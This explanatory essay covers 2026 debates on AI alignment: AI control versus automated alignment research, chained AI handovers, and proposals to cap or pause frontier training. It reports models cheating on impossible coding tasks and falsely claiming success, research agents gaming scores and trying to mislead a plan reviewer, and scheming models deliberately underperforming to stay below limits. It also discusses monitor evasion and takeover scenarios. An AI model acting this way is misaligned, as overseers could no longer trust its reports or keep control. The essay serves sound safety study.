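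### Whether a threshold changes the problem in kind

Most of the disagreement is about whether gaining the ability to take over changes an AI's situation in a way that matters for alignment. A commenter under *A non-review* agreed that the situations before and after differ, but compared the change to moving a machine from America to Australia, where it usually still works. Another replied that an AI able to take over has an incentive to betray people, which weaker AIs mostly lack, and suspected that the two sides just had different intuitions.

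The ability to take over may not arrive at a single moment. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes cases where one AI could do this alone from cases where it would need others to cooperate. Barak objects to treating takeover as a single event because it would require several abilities that probably develop at different times. An AI that needed accomplices would have to trust them not to expose it, and developers might learn something if the alliance failed. But even if the ability to take over develops gradually, there is still a critical threshold if a failure beyond it is permanent.

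The company Mechanize also objects, in a critique that *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could falsify. This is partly right, since the treacherous turn and successful alignment both predict that weak AIs will behave well. A commenter replies that an AI which knows it cannot take over may not try, so its failure to try is weak evidence against their argument.

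Some parts of the argument can be tested, though. An AI crosses a smaller threshold whenever it gains a new option, such as internet access or permission to work for days without supervision. Researchers could record their predictions before each step and check afterwards how often alignment carried over without repairs. The record from 2026 is not encouraging, because OpenAI's long-running model and Mythos 5 both failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. But people noticed these failures and learned from them, as Barak would expect.

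A commenter who found Yudkowsky and Soares's case plausible said their expectations would change if the failure rate on current safety tests fell to near zero, or if humans completely understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. Another commenter warned against the first goal, because researchers trying to drive a failure rate to zero will treat every reduction as progress. Full understanding of a small model would be harder to fake, but researchers would still have to show that the same methods work on a much larger AI that may resist them.

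## Wentworth and Shlegeris on having weaker AI solve alignment

If people use the weaker stages only to contain AI, they will end up knowing no more about aligning a superintelligence than when they started. The most ambitious plan for those stages is to have early AGI work out how to align its successors. OpenAI hopes its planned automated researcher will also do alignment research, but says that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the plan will most likely fail because the AI's research will be wrong and developers won't notice. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives more weight to the danger that early AI will sabotage the work.

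### Wentworth's argument

AI control is a research programme that looks for safety measures that would prevent disaster even if an AI were misaligned and trying to defeat them. It concentrates on the first AIs that are extremely useful, and according to Wentworth most of the people working on it don't expect their methods to hold a superintelligence. They hope that AI under control can do the research that superintelligence will require. Wentworth attacked this hope in January 2025 in a LessWrong post, *The Case Against AI Control Research*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

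1. Superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems, and nobody knows how to solve them.
2. Early AGI is much weaker, so most of the danger comes from later systems.
3. The most important question about early AGI is therefore whether its research really solves those problems.
4. It will probably produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
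5. Developers will probably accept this work, because they have experience only with weaker AI and cannot test a solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives.
6. Control research tries to prevent deliberate sabotage, but an AI can produce slop without sabotaging anything.
7. Control research therefore does little to reduce the total danger.

Wentworth describes several ways step 5 could happen. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. They might ask it to criticise its own proposal and get a convincing defence, since it is easier to find an argument that sounds good to a few particular people than to solve the problem. They might examine the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and take this as a sign that its answers are right. In other cases the research is good, but the company is too large and hard to steer,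 and it implements a simplified version that doesn't work.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AGI schemes successfully. A 20% chance would be one of the largest risks anyone has ever faced. It is a small part of the total risk only if the danger from later systems is close to certain, as Wentworth thinks it is unless someone solves the technical problems first.

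### Shlegeris's reply and the debate they didn't have

Shlegeris replied in the comments that the post gave a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but he didn't find it a convincing reason to spend less than about 20% of safety research effort on control. He wrote that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research "seems quite robustly good for reducing AI risk", and that sceptics should have to explain why people could safely ignore such sabotage. He added that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". He also wanted people to study how to get good research out of AI that isn't scheming, but considered that a separate problem from control.

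About eight months later, Wentworth explained why he had not answered: "We've identified a crux, and that's the state of things." He expected scheming by early AGI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite, and neither had argued the point.

Another commenter tried the argument with made-up numbers, giving early AGI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and later AI a 99% chance. The chance of getting through both stages is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. A billion dollars of control research cuts the first risk to 5%, which raises the overall chance to 0.95%. A billion dollars of alignment research cuts the second risk to 98%, which raises the overall chance to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are worth the money. These numbers support that conclusion, but they also support Wentworth's ranking, because alignment research raises the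 overall chance 18 times as much. The ranking is much less clear if later AI is less dangerous. If the second risk is 20% and a billion dollars again doubles the odds of avoiding it, alignment research adds 8 percentage points and control research adds 4.

Another objection in the comments is that companies can use any method of getting useful research out of AI to build superintelligence sooner. Suppose that at human speed, solving alignment would take 20 years and building superintelligence would take 10. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes two years and superintelligence one, so alignment still comes too late. Shlegeris answered that this is a problem for most plans that don't include a pause. That is true, but the plan then needs either a pause or AI that speeds up alignment research more than other research.

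### Why alignment research is hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute develop Wentworth's worry about slop in more detail. They argue that developers could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment of the next AI, even assuming that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and that a solution may exist.

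Their main reason is that nobody can safely test the real target, which is also the reason behind Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first critical try. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about an AI that could do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success. Human judgement on this task is also often systematically wrong.

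Scientists have made such mistakes before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They had decades to correct the mistake because it did no harm in the meantime. If developers are wrong about whether a superintelligence is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

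Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Developers train AI partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If reviewers are good at spotting bad statistics but poor at spotting bad assumptions, for example, the AI will learn to correct its statistics but not its assumptions. AI can also make mistakes no human would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Reviewers would also have far more research to check, and they would miss more if they hurried.

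Today's models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch this cheating because they know the tasks are impossible, but in open-ended research they often won't know whether a task can be done.

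People can combine results badly even if every result is correct. Suppose developers start with a 20% suspicion that a new AI is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI minds work, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If a scheming AI would produce the same results as an aligned one when the assumption is wrong, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

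### Proofs, experiments and arguments

AI work in mathematics went very differently in 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts on open problems. Earlier models had produced proofs that were convincing but false, as slop in alignment research would be. A program called a proof checker can catch such proofs, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. As with the cautious checkers that screen programs for harm, being more intelligent or persuasive doesn't help anyone get a false proof past it.

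Some alignment research is like this, such as proving that a program never runs forbidden kinds of code. But as with the medical pump, the proof covers only the dangers somebody wrote down. Mathematicians have a milder version of this problem, since they have to make sure that a formal statement means what they intended. They usually agree about that, but nobody has a formal statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned.

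Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a useful way to sort the rest by distinguishing three kinds of research according to how people evaluate them. The table adds an example of each from alignment.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a score improved | Making a model lie less often on a fixed test |
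| Normal science, including mathematics | They use experiments, predictions and proofs | Testing whether a training method also works on a larger model |
| Conceptual research | They think about it | Deciding whether good behaviour in tests is evidence about a superintelligence |

Carlsmith thinks we have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He sees much of this research as normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. AI could do a huge amount of that work first, including experiments on how to detect scheming and how to judge research that people find hard to assess. The results would make it safer to automate the conceptual part.

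His target is an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could do the second without help could also do the first. Building an alignment MVP is probably much easier, and it might succeed where humans alone would fail. Humans could keep checking its work, so they would not have to hand everything over to it.

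Wentworth could accept all this and still expect failure, because an AI capable of excellent research may not produce it when its reviewers reward something else. Carlsmith treats this as one of the main ways to fail, along with scheming, and adds that developers might not give the work enough time, staff or computing power. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks that look easy to check contain many small judgements, such as which behaviour to test for and how to present the results. The share of alignment research that is easy to check may therefore be smaller than it looks.

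### A chain of handovers

Wentworth's main argument has only two stages, early AGI and superintelligence. With more stages, each generation of AI has to align the next one and make sure that it can and will do the same for its successor. Bowkis and colleagues call the generations Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. As in the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled, the hope is that each step will be small enough for the older agent to do the research needed to align the new one.

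If each handover independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that five in a row are all correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For ten, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

| Chance that each handover is correct | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The handovers are unlikely to be independent, and this could help. The plan fails if any one handover fails, so it is more likely to succeed if failures tend to occur together. Correlated failures have the opposite effect on defence in depth, which fails only when every layer does. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a particular alignment method is sound, and that a sound method works at every handover. Then there is a 90% chance that all ten handovers succeed, compared with 35% if each had an independent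 90% chance.

Each handover could also be less reliable than the one before. Later agents do research that people find harder to follow, so mistakes may become more common just as they become more dangerous. If the first handover has a 90% chance of being correct and each later one has a chance five points lower than the last, the chance that the first five are all correct is about 32%.

Good checks would help a great deal. Suppose each handover has a 90% chance of succeeding without checks, and people catch half of all faulty handovers before anyone relies on the new agent. If they redo each handover until they find no fault, five handovers in a row all succeed 76% of the time, and ten do 58% of the time. If people catch nine out of ten faulty handovers, the figures rise to 95% and 90%. But correlated errors make checks less effective. An agent with the same training data and parameters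 as the one whose work it checks will probably miss the same errors.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) argues that control eventually becomes infeasible, and that it is safest to defer to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. This makes the human part easier, since people would have to align only AI that is a little better than they are at safety research. However, that AI would then have to handle every later handover, and people would be less and less able to tell whether it had succeeded.

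### From weak-to-strong generalisation to automated researchers

Nobody can yet have humans supervise a superintelligence as an experiment, so in 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a substitute, weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model plays the part of the humans and labels examples, often wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels. The question is whether the strong model merely copies its teacher's mistakes or uses the labels to draw on what it already knows. Researchers score the result by the performance gap recovered:

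PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the best possible score is 80%, and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

In 2025, AI could do little research by itself. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research by an AI system. The researchers abandoned three of them early. The system finished the other, which was on AI safety, and reviewers valued it mainly for its careful negative results.

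In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and a suggested starting direction, and the copies shared findings through a forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

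The agents could submit unlimited answers and see each score, so the 0.97 probably includes some fitting to that particular test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, outside that test, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect the problem was their set-up rather than the idea, but Bowkis and colleagues' worry about substitutes applies even on this small scale.

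Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, one ran the code to see whether it worked. These are a mild form of slop and required no intent to sabotage the research. People caught the tricks because they understood the task well enough to see that the method didn't address the problem.

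### Ten alignment failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a broader set of problems. They chose ten alignment failures that already had tests, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods for a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

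The scoring discouraged some easy tricks. On each test, a method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The researchers then took the geometric mean across several tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another would have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of only 20%, so agents had to improve on all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

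The best methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The AI beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts.

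AI runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs that chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found, by contrast, that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. That study examined how new tests are created, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied the tests in advance. Human guidance may matter most before there is anything to score, which is also where Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues expect the difficulty. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that research agents were poor at locating hacks, which they would need to do to check one another's work.

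One of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes close to a real handover. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

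This is encouraging, but the handover was very easy. The two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 156 and 158. The researchers' own score covers only ten known failures, and they didn't test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also warn that there may be no tests for dangerous failures, perhaps because those failures were too minor in weaker models. Others may appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Alignment research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

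The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these they ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating, so any kind of cheating it doesn't recognise would be missing from the count.

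### Errors that build up and overseers nobody has checked

A chain can also go wrong without any single handover looking bad. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own answers. In each round, the model learned to answer as it would if it had also received a short, harmless remark, and the updated model served as the teacher for the next round. At first, the models responded safely to every harmful request in the training set. By the end, one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests on a separate test had risen from 31% to 97%.

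The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who measured only ability would have seen nothing wrong. The problem was worse in larger models. The experiment shows only that such errors can build up, because the rounds were small training updates rather than new generations of AI, and training on random harmless requests didn't have this effect. But the errors built up gradually, so a developer who ran the same safety test after every few rounds could have stopped in time.

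That may be hard to guarantee. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that if developers update an evaluator using work it has approved, they may reinforce its blind spots. For example, an evaluator that overlooks flattery will approve flattering answers, and if it learns from those answers, it will be even less likely to object to the next ones.

AI companies already use AI to oversee other AI, including in their own safety tests. Researchers from 13 countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research listed as a core gap that nobody has verified whether the overseers are aligned. If another AI watches the overseer, someone has to verify that AI too. At some point people have to judge an AI without relying on another one. They can do that best while the AI is still weak and often writes down what it intends to do, as many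 of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

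## The 2026 proposals to hold AI at weaker stages

If people can judge an AI best while it is still weak, they have a reason to keep it weak until they have finished judging it. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed roughly that. Developers would agree to slow down, or to stop at a certain level, until safety work caught up. The weaker stages would then last as long as people needed, rather than as long as takeoff allowed. Such an agreement also needs a way to tell how capable an AI is, which may be the harder part.

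### A limit with a milestone attached

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, though he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68. With invented details, a limit might work like this:

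1. Developers agree on a test text, a way of scoring it and a first limit of 0.70.
2. They also agree on a milestone, for example a new kind of monitor that catches 95 out of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour in a test run by outsiders.
3. A developer whose best model is at 0.74 carries on. Loss falls gradually during training, so the developer can see the limit coming.
4. If it reaches 0.70 before anyone has met the milestone, it waits. It can still sell its existing models, and it has a good reason to move researchers onto the monitor.
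5. Once a monitor passes the test, the developers set a new limit, say 0.66, with a new milestone.

At the faster rate that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, going from 0.74 to 0.70 would take about three months. If the monitor took 15 months to build, the developer would wait for a year. If it took two months, the developer wouldn't have to wait. The limit therefore delays the developer only if safety work is behind, while a pause of fixed length might end before that work is ready.

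The arrangement also encourages companies to use the time well, which the weaker-stages reply requires. But a company that loses money while it waits also has a reason to accept a poor monitor, so it matters a lot who runs the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, the first limit would either become permanent or be abandoned under pressure.

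### Reasons to measure loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on the size of training runs would miss. Kaplan says these improvements have been the main source of recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

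Pachocki's September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) may give a better reason, although he doesn't present it as one. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring to check how its models behave, and he writes that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that trainers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. A falling loss therefore tends to weaken one of developers' main safeguards, so it makes sense to limit how far loss in particular can fall until they have a replacement.

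Loss is probably also harder for a scheming AI to fake than other scores, because testers measure it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals. A model could in principle predict badly on purpose, but at that stage it probably has little reason to.

### Three drawbacks

Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports all three along with his figures. The table adds o1 and GPT-4.5 to the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3. AECI is an index of general capability.

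| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on capability. The same problem appears to a smaller degree in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

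Another drawback is that a company can alter its score by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily make its loss worse while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

Scores can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's. That lowers their average loss per token, so Anthropic would have to stop sooner than OpenAI even if its models predicted text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff said that adjusting is not hard.

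The choice of text is a bigger problem, since each company now uses its own private code. A common limit would require somebody to hold a shared text that no company could train on. Small errors would matter too, because a difference of 0.02 equals about seven weeks of OpenAI's progress at the recent rate.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. *An Alien Mind* supports him. Pachocki writes that a model with generally aligned thoughts can learn to bend them if it is trained enough on very hard objectives. OpenAI had also found that reinforcement learning may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the July attack. A limit on loss alone could therefore leave the finished models more capable and less well aligned. Lorica, citing Anthropic's post, adds that companies could use the wait to find better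 training methods, then advance quickly once the limit moved.

Kaplan would instead combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. Since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", the two scientists disagree mainly about how heavily loss should count. For the reply from weaker early stages, the ability to evade monitoring is probably the most useful of Kaplan's measures, because it compares an AI with the safeguards it actually faces. A general capability score can stay modest even after one of those safeguards has stopped working.

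### Telling which stage AI has reached

Kaplan's measures all require tests of finished models, and such tests are getting less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that, in METR's evaluations of public models, abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Scales like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can't distinguish between models that solve nearly every task they're tested on. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a skilled person 40 hours, and a model solves almost all of them. Its score would be about the same whether it could handle 60-hour tasks or 600-hour tasks. Testers could write a 600-hour task, but somebody would have to work on it for 15 weeks to confirm how long it takes a person, and the company might have a better model by then.

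It is also unclear what the tests should cover. Pachocki notes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI can be very dangerous without matching people at everything, if it surpasses them at enough things. Because training improves easily measured abilities fastest, a high score may overstate a model's general ability. As Bilge argued, a low score doesn't rule out a dangerous ability.

A model might also do badly on purpose. Suppose developers agree to hold back any model that can solve more than half of a set of research tasks. A model that can solve 80% of them would score exactly half by deliberately failing three-eighths of the tasks it can solve. Examiners usually look for cheating that raises scores, but here a scheming model would benefit from a low score, and so would a company that hoped to continue development. That is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests, although they can miss deliberate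 failures too.

Developers could allow for errors in their tests by setting limits early. If the tests might be wrong by six months of progress, developers should stop six months before the point that worries them. But a wider margin means giving up more progress, which makes companies less likely to accept the limit.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

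Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want training to stop. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if people spend it on alignment.

He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". So a weaker stage can be too weak to teach people much. The best time to slow down is when AI already shows the problems that matter but can't yet do lasting damage. AI had probably reached that stage by July 2026, and if Amodei's forecast is right, it won't stay there long.

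One difficulty is that alignment research has often depended on better AI. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only with reasoning models. If that pattern continues, researchers who work with the same models for years may eventually run out of things to learn from them. This favours a slowdown over a complete stop.

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that states should be free to go further than a federal law and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he calls the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate" and objects that Anthropic,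 by racing to stay ahead, induces others to race too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether a slowdown would favour the leader depends on its design. Under a fixed limit, the leader has to stop first and the others catch up. If every company works at half speed instead, a four-month lead becomes an eight-month lead. Anthropic therefore has more reason to prefer a speed limit, while its rivals have more reason to accept a fixed one.

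### Limits on computing power

Stein-Perlman thinks restricting the models that companies create is a mistake, because the companies would keep collecting better algorithms. He would rather cap the total computing power used for capability research. When OpenAI restricted one class of models in August, most of the computing moved to other classes, and a cap on the total would prevent that.

Companies would then argue about what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that should still work if companies relabel what they do. Suppose a company uses 60 of every 100 units of computing to improve its models, and a cap allows it only 30. If it labels another 15 units of the same work as product development, it has cut that work by a quarter instead of a half. Westover and Sheffield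 would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would also limit safety research and outsiders' access to the models.

A cap on computing power also loses some of its effect as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, half the computing power achieves the same result. For this reason, a response quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase favors basing the cap on loss rather than computing power. However, researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms, so a cap that covers research would also slow those improvements.

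### Prohibition

Other people want governments to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. No government has enacted a ban.

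The best reason for a ban is that nobody can measure AI's progress well enough to stop just short of disaster. If a failure beyond some point would be permanent, people should stop well before it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The July attack supports this to some extent, since OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months later.

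Much like one of Pachocki's limits, the 2025 statement sets a level that nobody may cross until a condition is met. The two differ mainly in who decides whether it has been met, since companies might declare that a monitor has passed its test but can't declare a scientific consensus or public support. A ban is compatible with the weaker-stages reply, because it would keep AI at the stages where safeguards have a chance of working.

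The usual objection is that a law needs a definition, and no clear threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence. If an AI could do enormous damage with only some of the abilities of a superintelligence, a ban on AI that outperforms people at nearly everything might also come too late. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely.

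### Agreements so far

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House meeting, and that the government was considering whether to make the commitments binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later suggested that discussing loss could help the companies develop the safety standards they had promised, and hoped they would agree on common limits.

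In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is probably the best argument for starting there. But countries can accept general principles much more easily than a numerical limit, and at the present rate of progress AI will advance a lot in a year.

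| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed by six companies, voluntary | The companies, their boards and outside auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic, which wants governments to require them elsewhere | Outside groups such as METR |
| Common limits | Proposed, with no agreed number or milestone | Undecided; Pachocki suggests auditors, government agencies or international bodies for safety rules in general |
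| Caps on computing for capability research | Proposed | Someone who can inspect how companies use their chips |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | Independent checkers, not yet chosen |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bills introduced in Britain and the United States | Governments |

Embedded evaluators matter for most of the other measures, because an outsider who visits once can't easily tell what a company is training. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine training as well as finished models, which matters because OpenAI's agents did their damage before release.

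### If one developer stays out

If six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping to a limit for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all six keep to it is only 53%. Competition favours whoever drops the restrictions, as Vinge warned in 1993. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

In the United States, the most common reason given for opposing strict rules is competition with China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Trump didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China. Later in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The best argument for this position is that if one country holds back, it may only change who builds superintelligence first,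 and the winner may be less careful. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

How much this matters depends on how likely the rival is to win and how bad that would be. Let p be the risk of disaster if a country goes ahead at full speed, q the lower risk if it holds back and still gets there first, and r the risk if a rival gets there first. If holding back gives the rival a chance c of winning that it would not otherwise have had, holding back is safer when

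(1 − c) × q + c × r < p

If p is 20%, q is 10% and r is 30%, holding back is safer as long as c is below 50%. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would itself be a disaster should set r at 100%, and holding back is then safer only if c is below about 11%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to slow down.

A country can also reduce c. A rival that is eight months behind catches up eight months after the leader stops if it works at the leader's former speed, or after 16 months if it works at half that speed. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China for this sort of reason, while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's answer as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. However, a rival that stole the leader's algorithms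 might catch up almost at once.

Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help each side learn about accidents, but not check whether the other was keeping to a limit. An inspector could probably count the chips in a data centre, but would need access to the model itself to measure its loss. Rival states might therefore have to limit computing power, even if loss is the better guide to what an AI can do.
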